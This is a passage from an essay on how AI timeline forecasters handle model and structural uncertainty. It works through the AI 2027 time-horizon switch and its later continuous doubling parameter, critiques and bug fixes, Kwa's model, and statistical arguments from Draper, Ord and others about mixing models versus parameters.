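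$$(1-w)\times 70\% = 60\% \;\Rightarrow\; w \approx 14\%, \qquad (1-w)\times 90\% = 80\% \;\Rightarrow\; w \approx 11\%$$

A single weight of 12.5% would give 61% and 79%, which is close enough to match Halstead's round numbers. Treating the change as a mixture is an interpretation of his four figures, since he didn't describe it that way.

The extra component describes a world where progress is slower but the milestone can still be reached. If it stood for "never", the combined curve would level off at 87.5%, but Halstead's final forecast reaches 90% in January 2050. Even if the original model were certain of arrival by then, the component would need at least a 20% chance of arrival by the same date.

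A forecaster could also match the four figures by widening one lognormal distribution, but that would make very early dates more likely, whereas the added component makes them less likely. Two probabilities aren't enough to show which change Halstead had in mind. He gave reasons for both earlier and later dates. He thought that AI's research taste and investment in computing might be further along than the model assumed, but also that problems with AI's judgement and alignment might become a bottleneck, and that unknown factors should move the median later.

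For takeoff, the time from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Halstead wrote his corrections to the forecast as explicit rules for each run. Unlike the change from 70% to 60%, these rules can be checked or replaced by anyone. To represent automation of chip design and production, which the model omits, he gave each run a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years or no maximum, with equal probability. This reduces the chance of a takeoff longer than ten years to a quarter of its original value. To represent unknown bottlenecks, he gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, which reduces the chance of a takeoff shorter than six months by a quarter.

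### When the model itself may be wrong

A general argument supports this kind of adjustment. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write $q$ for the chance that the argument is flawed, $p_s$ for the chance of catastrophe if it is sound, and $p_f$ for the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The total risk is

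$$R = (1-q)\,p_s + q\,p_f$$

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

They gave evidence that flaws are at least this common. They cited a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also examined a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which put the risk of producing dangerous "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five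 years, two other researchers found a flaw in the safety case. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative.

Ord and colleagues thought the usual division between model and parameter uncertainty too crude for this purpose, so they separated the background theory, the model built from it and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the background theory was wrong, as nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The Earth is more than a hundred times older than his upper figure.

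Calculation errors are separate from both a model's intended structure $S$ and uncertainty about its parameters $\theta$. The AI Futures Project found a bug in its *AI 2027* model that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. The project attributed about half of the difference between its old and new estimates of that speed-up to the bug.

The argument has more force for timeline models than for particle physics, because timeline models have a much higher chance of a serious flaw than one in a thousand. For example, the fast model assigns a probability of 0.012% to a wait longer than 60 years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is inadequate, and a 25% chance of such a long wait if it is. The total probability of such a wait is then about 2.5%, roughly 200 times the model's own figure.

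The middle of the distribution barely moves. The fast model gives 50% by year 6. If the chance by then is 25% when the model is inadequate, the combined figure is 47.5%. Ord and colleagues likewise argue that allowing for flaws matters most when the calculated probability is very small or very close to one. They count a model as adequate if it is precise enough for the question at hand, so a timeline model could be adequate for its median but inadequate for its 99th percentile.

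### Whether a guess can correct a model

One could object that the forecaster made up the 10% and the 25%. A catch-all component for "the model is wrong" has no equations, so she can give it any tail she likes. Ord and colleagues concede that $p_f$, the chance of the event if the argument is flawed, is the hardest term to estimate and that people have very little idea what value to give it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies their argument to court cases, likewise does not settle how flawed a given risk estimate is.

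The objection is right about the exact number. For a wait longer than 60 years, different guesses give:

| Chance that the fast model is inadequate | 10% chance of such a wait if so | 50% chance if so |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 30% | 3% | 15% |

These totals differ by a factor of about 70, but even the smallest is 17 times the fast model's figure. Leaving out the catch-all is also a guess, and an extreme one, because it assigns zero probability to every flaw. The forecaster can defend saying that 0.012% is much too low without being able to defend any particular replacement.

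Ord and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to find how small the unknown term would have to be for the risk from the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

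The same approach works for a timeline. A forecaster might accept a 10% chance that the fast model is inadequate and still want to assign less than a 1% chance to a wait of more than 60 years. She then has to believe that, if the model is inadequate, the chance of such a long wait is below 10%. That belief may be justified, but she needs to give her reasons for it.

The argument also doesn't favour late dates. If a model gives a tiny probability to arrival next year, possible flaws in the model should raise that probability. Adding a component that gives no probability to arrival before 2035 lowers it instead. This is reasonable if the forecaster has a specific cause of delay in mind, such as a shortage of training data. But if the component is meant to allow for unknown mistakes, it covers only those that make a forecast too early, and the surprise of November 2026 was on the fast side.

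The best way to shrink the catch-all is to replace part of it with a model. A later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments. The first was that black holes should decay. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge as a dangerous one would have to. If that was also wrong, the survival of dense stars limited how fast black holes could grow. Each later argument covered some of the cases in which the previous one failed. The slow model in the timeline example similarly gives a reason for late arrival, which is that researchers must first find a new approach. Critics can dispute that reason separately from the model's 30-year median.

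Like Cotra's "none of these", a catch-all gains weight as years pass without arrival, and it can end up dominating the forecast. Suppose Halstead's adjustment was a component with a 12.5% weight and nothing before 2035, and that 2035 comes without an Automated Coder. The original model gave that outcome about 10%. By Bayes' rule, the component's weight rises to

$$\frac{0.125}{0.125 + 0.875 \times 0.10} \approx 59\%$$

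Most of the forecast would then rest on a component whose only stated property was that nothing would arrive before 2035.

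## One disputed assumption handled as a switch, a parameter and a separate method

Forecasters who can name the assumption they disagree about can model it directly instead of leaving it to a catch-all. The *AI 2027* forecasters did this for the question of whether AI time horizons grow exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponentially. They began with a switch between the two in April 2025 and replaced it with a continuous parameter that December. In August 2026 they added methods that don't use time horizons.

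### A switch with three settings

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, described the model behind the scenario's dates. It extrapolates the time horizon at 80% success until AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder. Each run draws one of three growth patterns at the start:

| Growth | Time for each new doubling | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | Months to Lifland's requirement | Months to Jurkovic's requirement |
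|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 10% less than the last | 45% | 40% | 37 | 29 |
| Exponential | the same | 45% | 50% | 73 | 45 |
| Subexponential | 10% more than the last | 10% | 10% | 168 | 71 |

The last two columns follow from the forecasters' central inputs, a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland required a horizon of 10 working years and Jurkovic one of 1.5 working months. The columns leave out AI's effect on research, as well as some smaller adjustments.

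The growth pattern matters more when a superhuman coder is assumed to need a longer horizon. Choosing exponential over superexponential growth adds 36 months to the forecast with Lifland's requirement but only 16 with Jurkovic's.

In the full model, Lifland's median parameters gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. These dates are only 20 months apart because automated research nearly halves the wait in both cases. As titotal pointed out, this automation also means that the "exponential" runs are not exponential in calendar time. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a note that the labels describe growth before automation.

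A switch makes a dispute easy to see. A reader who gives superexponential growth a 10% chance can replace Lifland's 45% and rerun the model. Even so, a commenter complained that the assumption that largely determined the median appeared only in a table, not in the summary. Lifland was open to making it more prominent.

The switch separated the rival assumptions less well. A switch reproduces a mixture only if each setting uses the inputs its supporters would choose, but all three settings used the same doubling time. METR's data had given about 7 months for 2019–2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and the forecasters compromised on 4.5. Someone who believes in one steady exponential would probably treat the recent acceleration as temporary and use 7 months, which raises the 73 months in the table to 114. The figure falls to 57 for someone who thinks AI has moved to a new, faster exponential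 and so uses 3.5 months.

The supplement's other method showed this problem more clearly. It started from the date when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the remaining gaps. The forecasters lowered the doubling time at that date to a median of 3 months, partly because growth might be superexponential by then, but they also used the lower figure in the exponential runs. When titotal objected, the AI Futures Project agreed that the implementation wasn't ideal, though it thought the effect on the results was small.

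A commenter also accused the forecasters of counting the same evidence twice. The forecasters had cited the recent acceleration in METR's data as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but AI's help with research, which the model included separately, could have caused that acceleration. Lifland answered that the two mechanisms are distinct, which is true, but the same acceleration can't count fully as evidence for both.

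### titotal's critique and the reply

The superexponential runs could cross any gap within 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. titotal also objected to the choice of curve, because many curves grow faster than an exponential and the switch offered only one.

To show why this mattered, titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's 11 data points. One had the forecasters' form, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the last, and titotal devised the other. They fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon, while the second gave a horizon of a few months. The forecast therefore depended on conceptual arguments for choosing one curve over the other.

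Lifland relied mainly on two arguments. The more general one starts from METR's definition, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. An AI that outperforms humans on coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if developers can build one with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

titotal found infinite horizons implausible, since a human with an enormous amount of time could accomplish a great deal. Lifland replied that some critics were thinking of a task's intrinsic difficulty. There may always be harder tasks, but on the human-relative definition an AI only has to succeed reliably at everything humans can do. In April, he and Jurkovic had been less sure themselves. They noted that METR scores an AI by its absolute success rate, so the horizon stays finite if that rate keeps falling as tasks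 get longer.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show when growth stops being close to exponential. Lifland accepted that it might stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, although he thought this unlikely.

He also argued that moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends heavily on specialized knowledge, while moving from one-year to two-year tasks depends more on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. He expected these skills to carry over to still longer tasks. titotal suspected that the opposite was true of language models, because people have published far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. Neither had a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

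In late 2025 the project conceded that its thinking about superexponential growth had been underdeveloped when it published the model, and that the recent acceleration was weak evidence. But it refused to lower the weight on superexponential growth, and Lifland now thought the weight should have been higher than 45%.

The project also defended the model's response to the starting horizon. It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume that the first doubling takes longer, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is.

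Suppose the horizon in early 2025 had been 7.5 minutes instead of 15. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the superexponential runs need one more doubling at the end, where doublings take less than a month, so the delay is only 0.8 months. If the extra doubling comes at the beginning, as the project recommended, it takes 5 months.

The second answer is more sensible, but the published code didn't produce it. The starting horizon and the doubling time should change together, so anyone who changed only one, like the Reddit user who started from 15 nanoseconds, got a misleading result. Lifland made a similar point about the switch in his May update to *Timelines Forecast*, warning that a much lower starting horizon should also reduce the probability of superexponential growth.

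titotal found another problem by running the model backward. It implied that AI had multiplied the speed of research by about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI had slowed researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

The cause was the bug mentioned in the previous section. The code was supposed to interpolate the speed-up minus one, but it interpolated the speed-up itself. If AI speeds up research 1.1-fold today and a superhuman coder would speed it up 8.5-fold, the intended value halfway there is

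$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} = 1.87$$

while the code gave $\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} = 3.06$. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the error had made the median about nine months too early.

With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched past time horizons much better and the exponential curve matched them worse. The project admitted that the good match was partly luck, because nobody had run this check before publication.

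The project also accepted that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trend did not come from the model. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and a coding error meant that the curve didn't match the caption either. The project pointed out that the curve had predicted longer horizons for 2025 than the model's central run, so new data would have looked more favourable to short timelines if compared with a real run. That is a fair defence of how the project had interpreted the new data, but readers who used the graph to judge superexponential growth were judging a different curve from the one in the forecast.

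### What moved the median

Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the bug accounts for nine months of that 27-month shift, and Lifland's May 2025 update accounts for the other 18. Another critic, Peter Johnson, suggested or inspired all the changes in that update. The project paid Johnson and titotal \$500 each.

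In an appendix to *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland lists the effect of each change on the median:

| Change in May 2025 | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about software's current share of progress | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10% change per doubling | 1 month later |
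| Higher estimate of software's current share of progress | 1 month earlier |

These effects add up to 21 months instead of 18 because each is estimated from 5,000 runs. Changes to the growth pattern, which had attracted much of the criticism, accounted for only about six months. Changes to the treatment of diminishing returns, which was the same for every setting of the switch, moved the date more than twice as far. Critics of biological anchors had similarly concentrated on the choice of anchor, while the shared growth rate had the larger error.

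The May version also changed the switch so that superexponential growth applied from the start in 25% of runs and could begin later in the others, with a probability that rose as the time horizon lengthened. This matched Lifland's argument about long tasks better than a single draw at the start. It also avoided the mistake of redrawing a fixed fact at every step, because Lifland believed the growth pattern could change during a run.

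The new rule delayed the median by five months in the time-horizon method but brought it forward by one month in the benchmark method. The benchmark method starts from a longer horizon, where superexponential growth is more likely.

### One continuous factor

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the switch with a number, $d$, which measures how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. If the first doubling needs $\tau$ factors of ten of effective compute, the second needs $d\tau$ and the third $d^2\tau$, so $n$ doublings need

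$$\tau\,\frac{1-d^n}{1-d}$$

Growth is superexponential if $d$ is below 1, exponential at 1 and subexponential above 1. Lifland's median was 0.92. For the 16.3 doublings between 15 minutes and 10 working years, the requirement is:

| $d$ | Effective compute needed, in multiples of $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.2 |
| 0.90 | 8.2 |
| 0.92 | 9.3 |
| 0.96 | 12.1 |
| 1.00 | 16.3 |
| 1.04 | 22.4 |
| 1.10 | 37.2 |

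The original switch allowed only the rows for 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10, so a forecaster who expected mild acceleration had to give some probability to strong acceleration and some to none. With a continuous factor, she can set the factor to 0.96 instead.

With a continuous distribution over the factor, new observations can also concentrate probability at the true value. If that value is 0.96, a switch can't do this, because observations can only shift weight between its two values, 0.90 and 1.00.

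In practice, a forecaster can learn little about $d$ from time-horizon data. Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Four doublings then take 18 months if $d = 1$ and 16 months if $d = 0.92$. Overestimating the latest time horizon by a third would create about the same difference. Over all 16.3 doublings, however, the two values give 73 months and 42 months, so the choice of $d$ moves the date by about two and a half years.

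Kokotajlo also doubted that the acceleration since 2024 was much evidence about $d$. Progress had sped up on other benchmarks too, including ones where he had no reason to expect superexponential growth. He thought the more likely cause was a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which companies couldn't continue at the same pace once it took up most of their training compute.

Lifland therefore relied heavily on judgement. He ruled out values such as 0.7 partly because they fit past data badly. He also estimated how hard doublings would be at different horizons, and only then checked what this implied for the curve. His estimates suggested that a constant $d$ made growth too superexponential at short horizons compared with long ones. He expected the superexponential effect to become substantial only when tasks took weeks or months. The May 2025 switch could represent such a late change,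 which a constant $d$ cannot do. Lifland tried other functions but found none that matched his intuitions better and was comparably simple.

The continuous factor also made the disagreement harder to see. Lifland's median of 0.92 means that he gave superexponential growth a probability of more than half, up from 45%, but readers have to infer this. A continuous distribution gives exactly exponential growth a probability of zero. This hardly affects the dates, since factors of 0.99 and 1.01 give similar results to 1, but the table no longer shows how likely the forecaster thought plain exponential growth was.

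### How far the factor moves the date

Setting $d$ to 1, which makes growth exponential, delayed Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, when his other parameters stayed the same. If he also assumed that time horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as they had recently, the date was 2030. Assuming exponential growth therefore made much less difference when he also changed the doubling time.

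He wasn't sure that he should hold his other parameters fixed. If time horizons grow exponentially, he would interpret them differently, and the horizon that an Automated Coder needs might change too. The switch had the same problem with its shared doubling time. Even after turning a structural dispute into a number, a modeler still has to choose the other inputs conditionally on that number.

Others who tried $d = 1$ got different dates. One reader reported 2042, and METR's note gives the 2028 to 2049 range mentioned earlier. The effect of $d$ depends on the first doubling, the required horizon and the later growth of compute, so no single figure describes the model's sensitivity to it. The forecasters also allow values above 1, which can delay the Automated Coder indefinitely.

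Kwa took the wide range as a reason to avoid time horizons, but the range is also useful information. The forecasters were uncertain about the growth pattern before they introduced $d$, and assuming a fixed exponential trend would have hidden how much depended on that pattern. Kwa's stronger point is that people disagree about what a very long time horizon means. Better data can't settle that disagreement, although they can narrow the range of a well-defined parameter.

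Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons, and METR's note describes its lack of superexponential capability growth as a deliberately conservative assumption. In effect, Kwa set the switch to "no superexponential growth" with 100% probability. This makes the model simpler, but its output doesn't include any uncertainty about that assumption.

### Other methods alongside the trend

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed. The August 2026 mixture added uplift and revenue to the time-horizon method.

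The new methods avoid much of the dispute because the dispute comes partly from the choice of metric. Lifland's main argument for superexponential growth depends on measuring AI against human completion times, which allows the horizon to become infinite. But his best guess was that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the revenue method uses, would rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

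Mixing methods limits how far a change to one of them can move the forecast. Suppose the time-horizon method has a weight of 25%, and all the methods initially give the fast model's distribution, with a median of 6 years. Someone then decides that growth is exponential, which moves the time-horizon method's median to 11 years without changing its spread on a log scale. The mixture's median moves only 11 months later, compared with five years if the forecast used that method alone.

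The late tail is more sensitive to $d$. The chance of a wait longer than 20 years rises from 2.7% to 6.3%, and most of that 6.3% comes from the time-horizon method. A forecaster who cares about late dates still has to form a view on $d$.

The other methods have their own growth assumptions. Forecasters can disagree about these too, though a mistake about one trend need not affect the others.

Comparing the methods also gives a new kind of evidence about $d$. If setting $d$ to 1 still delayed the time-horizon method's dates by about five years, they would no longer be close to those from the uplift and revenue methods. The agreement that surprised the team in August is therefore slight evidence for superexponential growth in time horizons. It is only slight because the same forecasters chose the parameters for all three methods, and because a longer required horizon or a slower first doubling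 could cancel the effect of a lower $d$.

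## Where to draw the line between a parameter and a model

The *AI 2027* forecasters represented one disagreement about time horizons first as a choice between models and later as a parameter within one model. If forecasters can move an assumption from one to the other that easily, the distinction may be only bookkeeping. Statisticians argued about this in the discussion that the Royal Statistical Society printed with Draper's 1995 paper.

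### Two views of the line

John Pratt, one of the discussants, wrote that structural uncertainty differs from parametric uncertainty "only in analytical form, not in kind or principle". A mixture of models is equivalent to a simulation with a switch, where the model's label is one more parameter to draw, and this supports his view.

Draper agreed with Pratt and offered a historical parallel. Until the early 1900s, statisticians estimated a standard deviation from their data and then calculated as if they knew it exactly. William Gosset's t-distribution treats the standard deviation as uncertain by averaging over bell curves of different widths. With five observations, this makes a 95% interval about 42% wider. The interval is the same whether we call the result a model with an uncertain parameter or a mixture of many models.

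Two other discussants, Alan Gelfand and Bani Mallick, denied that the distinction was only a matter of words. They argued that a parameter has a meaning only within a structure, so nobody can say how probable its values are before choosing the structure. Draper accepted this and agreed that $\theta_S$ would be a better symbol than $\theta$. But he thought the problem mattered less for forecasts, because a future event means the same thing in every model. The same is true of an arrival date if all the models forecast the same milestone.

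Once a forecaster has chosen every probability, calling something a parameter or a model doesn't change the final curve. But where she draws the line affects which probabilities she has to think about. If she uses a switch, she chooses a weight for each rival and gives no probability to the values between them, whereas with a continuous parameter she chooses a range and gives some probability to everything inside it.

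### Rivals inside one equation

The simplest case for using a parameter is a dispute in which both sides' equations are special cases of a more general one. Adding a parameter that moves smoothly from one to the other is called continuous model expansion. In an early example that Draper describes, R. A. Fisher had analysed Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights by assuming that the errors followed a bell curve. George Box and George Tiao reanalysed them with errors whose density was proportional to

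$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\,|e|^{2/(1+\alpha)}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the distribution is Fisher's bell curve. Positive values, up to 1, make large errors more common, and values near −1 make the distribution almost flat between two limits.

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model disagree in a similar way about how compute $K$ and labour $H$ combine to produce research. The AI Futures Model uses a function with constant elasticity of substitution, while Kwa's model uses the Cobb-Douglas form:

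$$X_{\text{CES}} = \left(aK^r + (1-a)H^r\right)^{1/r}, \qquad X_{\text{CD}} = K^a H^{1-a}$$

The Cobb-Douglas form is the limit of the CES form as $r$ approaches 0. When $r$ is small, $K^r$ is close to $1 + r\ln K$, and $\ln X_{\text{CES}}$ approaches $a\ln K + (1-a)\ln H$, the logarithm of the Cobb-Douglas form.

The AI Futures Model's median for $r$ is about −0.15, which is close to 0, and the plausible range includes 0 according to METR's note. Kwa asked Lifland why he hadn't chosen Cobb-Douglas. Kwa recalls Lifland answering that unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, which Lifland found implausible. Kwa found this less implausible, and also argued that the choice has little effect because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters.

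A calculation with $a = 0.5$ supports him on the second point. If one input grows and the other stays fixed, research output grows by these factors:

| Growth of one input | $r = -0.15$ | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 6.8 | 10 |
| Million-fold | 46 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 102 | unlimited |

The two forms differ by a tenth to a third over the range Kwa expects, so a forecaster can sample $r$ from values around −0.15 and doesn't need a second model.

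The models also differ on whether extra work on one research task can make up for too little on another. Kwa allows no substitution. In the AI Futures Model, the substitution parameter $r$ is about −2, which Kwa describes as very weak substitution. His own assumption corresponds to an $r$ of minus infinity, which no finite range can include. But the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-r)$, is one third at $r = -2$ and zero at minus infinity, so a forecaster who samples the elasticity instead of $r$ can cover both assumptions with a range from zero to one third.

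This second difference can be large when most tasks are automated. Suppose AI does a share $f$ of the tasks at unlimited speed and humans divide their time equally among the rest. Without substitution, research labour becomes $1/(1-f)$ times as productive. With $r = -2$, the factor is $1/(1-f)^{1.5}$. At 50% automation the factors are 2 and 2.8, but at 99% they are 100 and 1,000. The AI Futures Model makes automated work only somewhat faster than human work at first, so the difference would start out smaller.

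### Whether the values in between are credible

One equation may contain both rivals even though nothing between them makes sense. In the two-model example, either current methods suffice or researchers must first find a new approach. A forecaster could replace the switch with a continuous parameter that moves the median from 6 to 30 years, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and adjusts the spread in proportion. The results are quite different:

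| | Switch | Continuous parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 3 years | 7% | 3% |
| Arrival between years 10 and 20 | 20% | 32% |
| Arrival after year 40 | 17% | 9% |

Replacing the switch with a continuous parameter moves probability from both tails to the middle. This is an improvement if the obstacle could be partial, such as a missing idea that slows progress without stopping it. If the obstacle either exists or doesn't, the continuous version gives too little probability to both very early and very late dates. If its strength could lie anywhere in the range, a switch gives those dates too much.

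Andrew Grieve, another of Draper's discussants, described medical trials in which each patient receives two treatments in turn. If the first treatment has no lingering effect, researchers can compare the two treatments within each patient. If they allow for a lingering effect of unknown size, they have to compare different patients, which is much less precise. Grieve therefore wanted to keep "no lingering effect" as a separate possibility. Draper replied that the sudden loss of precision might point to a problem in how Grieve had set up the analysis.

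Grieve's other example concerned the shelf life of drugs. Manufacturers test several batches, and US regulators recommended a statistical test of whether all the batches deteriorate at the same rate. A careful laboratory measures precisely enough to detect tiny differences between batches, so it is more likely to fail the test than a careless one. To solve this, Draper treated the amount of variation between batches as an uncertain quantity, because real batches are more likely to differ slightly than to be identical.

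A forecaster can also combine the two approaches by giving one value of a continuous parameter a probability of its own. Oakley (2009), in *An Overview of Structural Model Uncertainty*, illustrates this with a patient's response to treatment, which may or may not depend on age. One could compare a model that includes age with a model that leaves it out. Or one could keep a single model,

$$\text{response} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{age} + \text{error}$$

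and give $\beta = 0$ a positive probability. In a timeline model, a forecaster could similarly put 30% on exactly exponential growth and spread the other 70% over faster and slower growth. That would keep the continuous range while still showing how seriously she takes the plain exponential.

The number of separate models should also depend on how much data is available. David Spiegelhalter pointed out in the same discussion that, as observations accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to whichever model on a fixed list is closest to the truth, even if none is very close. He recommended a few distinct models for small samples and much finer gradations for large ones. Timeline forecasters have little data on most disputed assumptions, so a short list is usually adequate.

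### A boundary that changes the answer

Some parameters have a value at which the model's behaviour changes completely. One example is the ceiling of the automation curve, which is 105% for coding in the AI Futures Model and exactly 100% for AI research in Kwa's model. Kwa called the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

If the ceiling is $c$ and the target is a share $x$ of tasks, the effective compute needed beyond the curve's midpoint, in factors of ten, is

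$$\frac{1}{v}\log_{10}\frac{x}{c-x}$$

With $1/v = 2.85$, the middle of Kwa's range, this gives:

| Ceiling | To reach 99% | To reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 105% | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 101% | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 100.1% | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| 100.01% | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 100% | 5.7 | never |

Whether a boundary matters depends on the milestone as well as the equation. For a milestone of 99% automation, the ceiling is an ordinary parameter. Lowering it from 105% to 100% adds 2.2 factors of ten, or about two years at the initial pace in Kwa's model. For full automation, each tenfold reduction in the ceiling's margin above 100% adds 2.85 factors of ten, and when the margin reaches zero, there is no date.

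The forecaster can still use one parameter here, but she has to check how much probability lies on each side of 100%, because two ranges that may both look like modest uncertainty can give very different chances of never reaching full automation. If she draws the ceiling evenly between 100% and 110%, every run eventually gets there, but if she draws it evenly between 95% and 105%, half the runs never do. It is safer to set the probability of never reaching full automation first, as a separate switch, and then choose a range of ceilings for the runs that can reach it.

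### Inputs with one name and two meanings

The same symbol can stand for different quantities in two equations. Draper's example was logit and probit, two standard curves for turning a score into a probability. Analysts can fit both to the same data with the same predictors, and both have a coefficient called $\beta$. But increasing the score from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73% with logit and to 84% with probit, so an estimate of $\beta$ from one model would be wrong in the other.

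The same thing happens with the share of research tasks that AI can do. In Kwa's model, his range of 25% to 50% for January 2026 means that AI makes researchers between 1.33 and 2 times as productive. Suppose a survey shows convincingly that the true factor is 2. Without substitution between tasks, the share must then be 50%, but with $r = -2$ and unlimited AI speed, it is 37%. A forecaster who copied 50% into the model with $r = -2$ would be assuming a factor of 2.8 instead of 2.

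The forecaster should therefore start from the observable quantity, here the gain in productivity, and use it to work out the share separately in each model. The same evidence can then inform every model without requiring the same value for the share in each.

Expanding a single equation also takes care. Andrew Gelman and Xiao-Li Meng, who generally preferred a continuous class of models to averaging separate ones, warned that building such a class often takes extra work to make sure the individual parameters still make sense. For example, changing the units of compute doesn't affect the weight $a$ in the Cobb-Douglas form of the research equation. But with $r = -0.15$, if compute is measured in units a thousand times smaller, $a$ has to change from 0.50 to 0.74 to describe the same process.

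One solution is to measure compute and labour relative to their present levels. Then $a$ is the percentage by which research output rises today for each 1% of extra compute, whatever the value of $r$. The forecaster can therefore draw $a$ and $r$ in the same run.

### Copies of one model

A list of models can also give one idea too much weight because several people have written it down. Suppose someone adds a copy of the fast model to the two-model example under a different name, and the forecaster weights all three equally. The fast assumption now has two thirds of the probability. Without any new evidence, the chance of a wait longer than 40 years falls from about 17% to 12%, and the median falls from 12.7 years to 8.8.

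John Tukey raised this problem with Draper by imagining one model with wide uncertainty and either three or twelve others with narrow uncertainty, all consistent with the data. If the wide model gives a 20% chance of some extreme outcome and the others give almost none, equal weighting gives about 5% with three narrow models and about 1.5% with twelve. Tukey thought this was quite wrong, since the wide model might be the closest to reality.

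Draper proposed dropping the copies or splitting among them the weight that their common prediction deserves. He also advised choosing plausible models whose predictions differ, which he called "staking out the corners in model space". Tukey wanted to reject the models that the data made unreasonable and then rely on the most cautious of the rest. That works poorly for AI timelines, because which model is most cautious depends on who is using the forecast. A safety team may need to prepare for the earliest plausible date, while a pension fund may care more about a late one.

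To find copies, the forecaster should compare the models' predictions for the quantity and range of dates she cares about, because comparing equations isn't enough. The Cobb-Douglas form and the form with $r = -0.15$ look different but give almost the same output over a tenfold change in inputs. The curves with ceilings of 100.01% and 100% give completely different predictions about full automation, even though they look the same. She should also compare the evidence behind each model, since two models that reach the same dates from separate evidence are not copies.

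A continuous parameter avoids much of this problem because probability is assigned to ranges of values. Listing both 0.50 and 0.51 as possible values doesn't make that part of the range more likely.

### One equation scaled up and down

A list of models with the copies removed still omits the models that nobody has built. DeGennaro, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Model Structural Inference Using Local Dynamic Operators*, made this objection to the usual practice in fields such as climate science, where analysts compare the models that various groups happen to have developed. Such a collection leaves out many other structures that would be just as reasonable.

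They proposed instead to write the rules of a physical simulation as a weighted sum of simple terms. Each existing model then becomes one set of coefficients, and analysts can explore nearby coefficients that correspond to models nobody has written. They tested the approach on equations for shallow, rotating water.

The number of coefficients can become unmanageable. With three variables at each of nine neighbouring points, the full version with squares and products needs 1,218. DeGennaro and colleagues reduced the number by using known physics, including conservation of energy. Timeline modelers have no comparable law to rule out unreasonable equations, so they have to rely more on judgement.

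Engineers who assess earthquake hazard have adopted a simpler version of the same idea. They use equations that predict how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Traditionally, they weight several published equations. Some now take one central equation, called a backbone, and scale its predictions up and down. Published equations often rely on overlapping data, so a weighted set can contain near-copies and may not cover the full range of plausible shaking. With a backbone, engineers choose that range directly and don't have to judge the probability that a particular equation is right.

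The continuous version of the two-model example mostly stretches one distribution of waiting times. This method is easy to explain and leaves no gaps between models, but it can't represent every disagreement. If a model gives no probability to "never", multiplying all its waiting times by two or ten won't add any. A single scaling factor also can't make near dates earlier and far dates later, which a forecaster might want if she expects fast progress followed by a bottleneck.

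### An explicit error term

Instead of adding rivals, a forecaster can keep one model and estimate how wrong it might be. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan developed this approach in 2001 for computer simulations. If $f(X)$ is the model's output at the true values of its inputs and $Z$ is the real quantity, then

$$Z = f(X) + \delta$$

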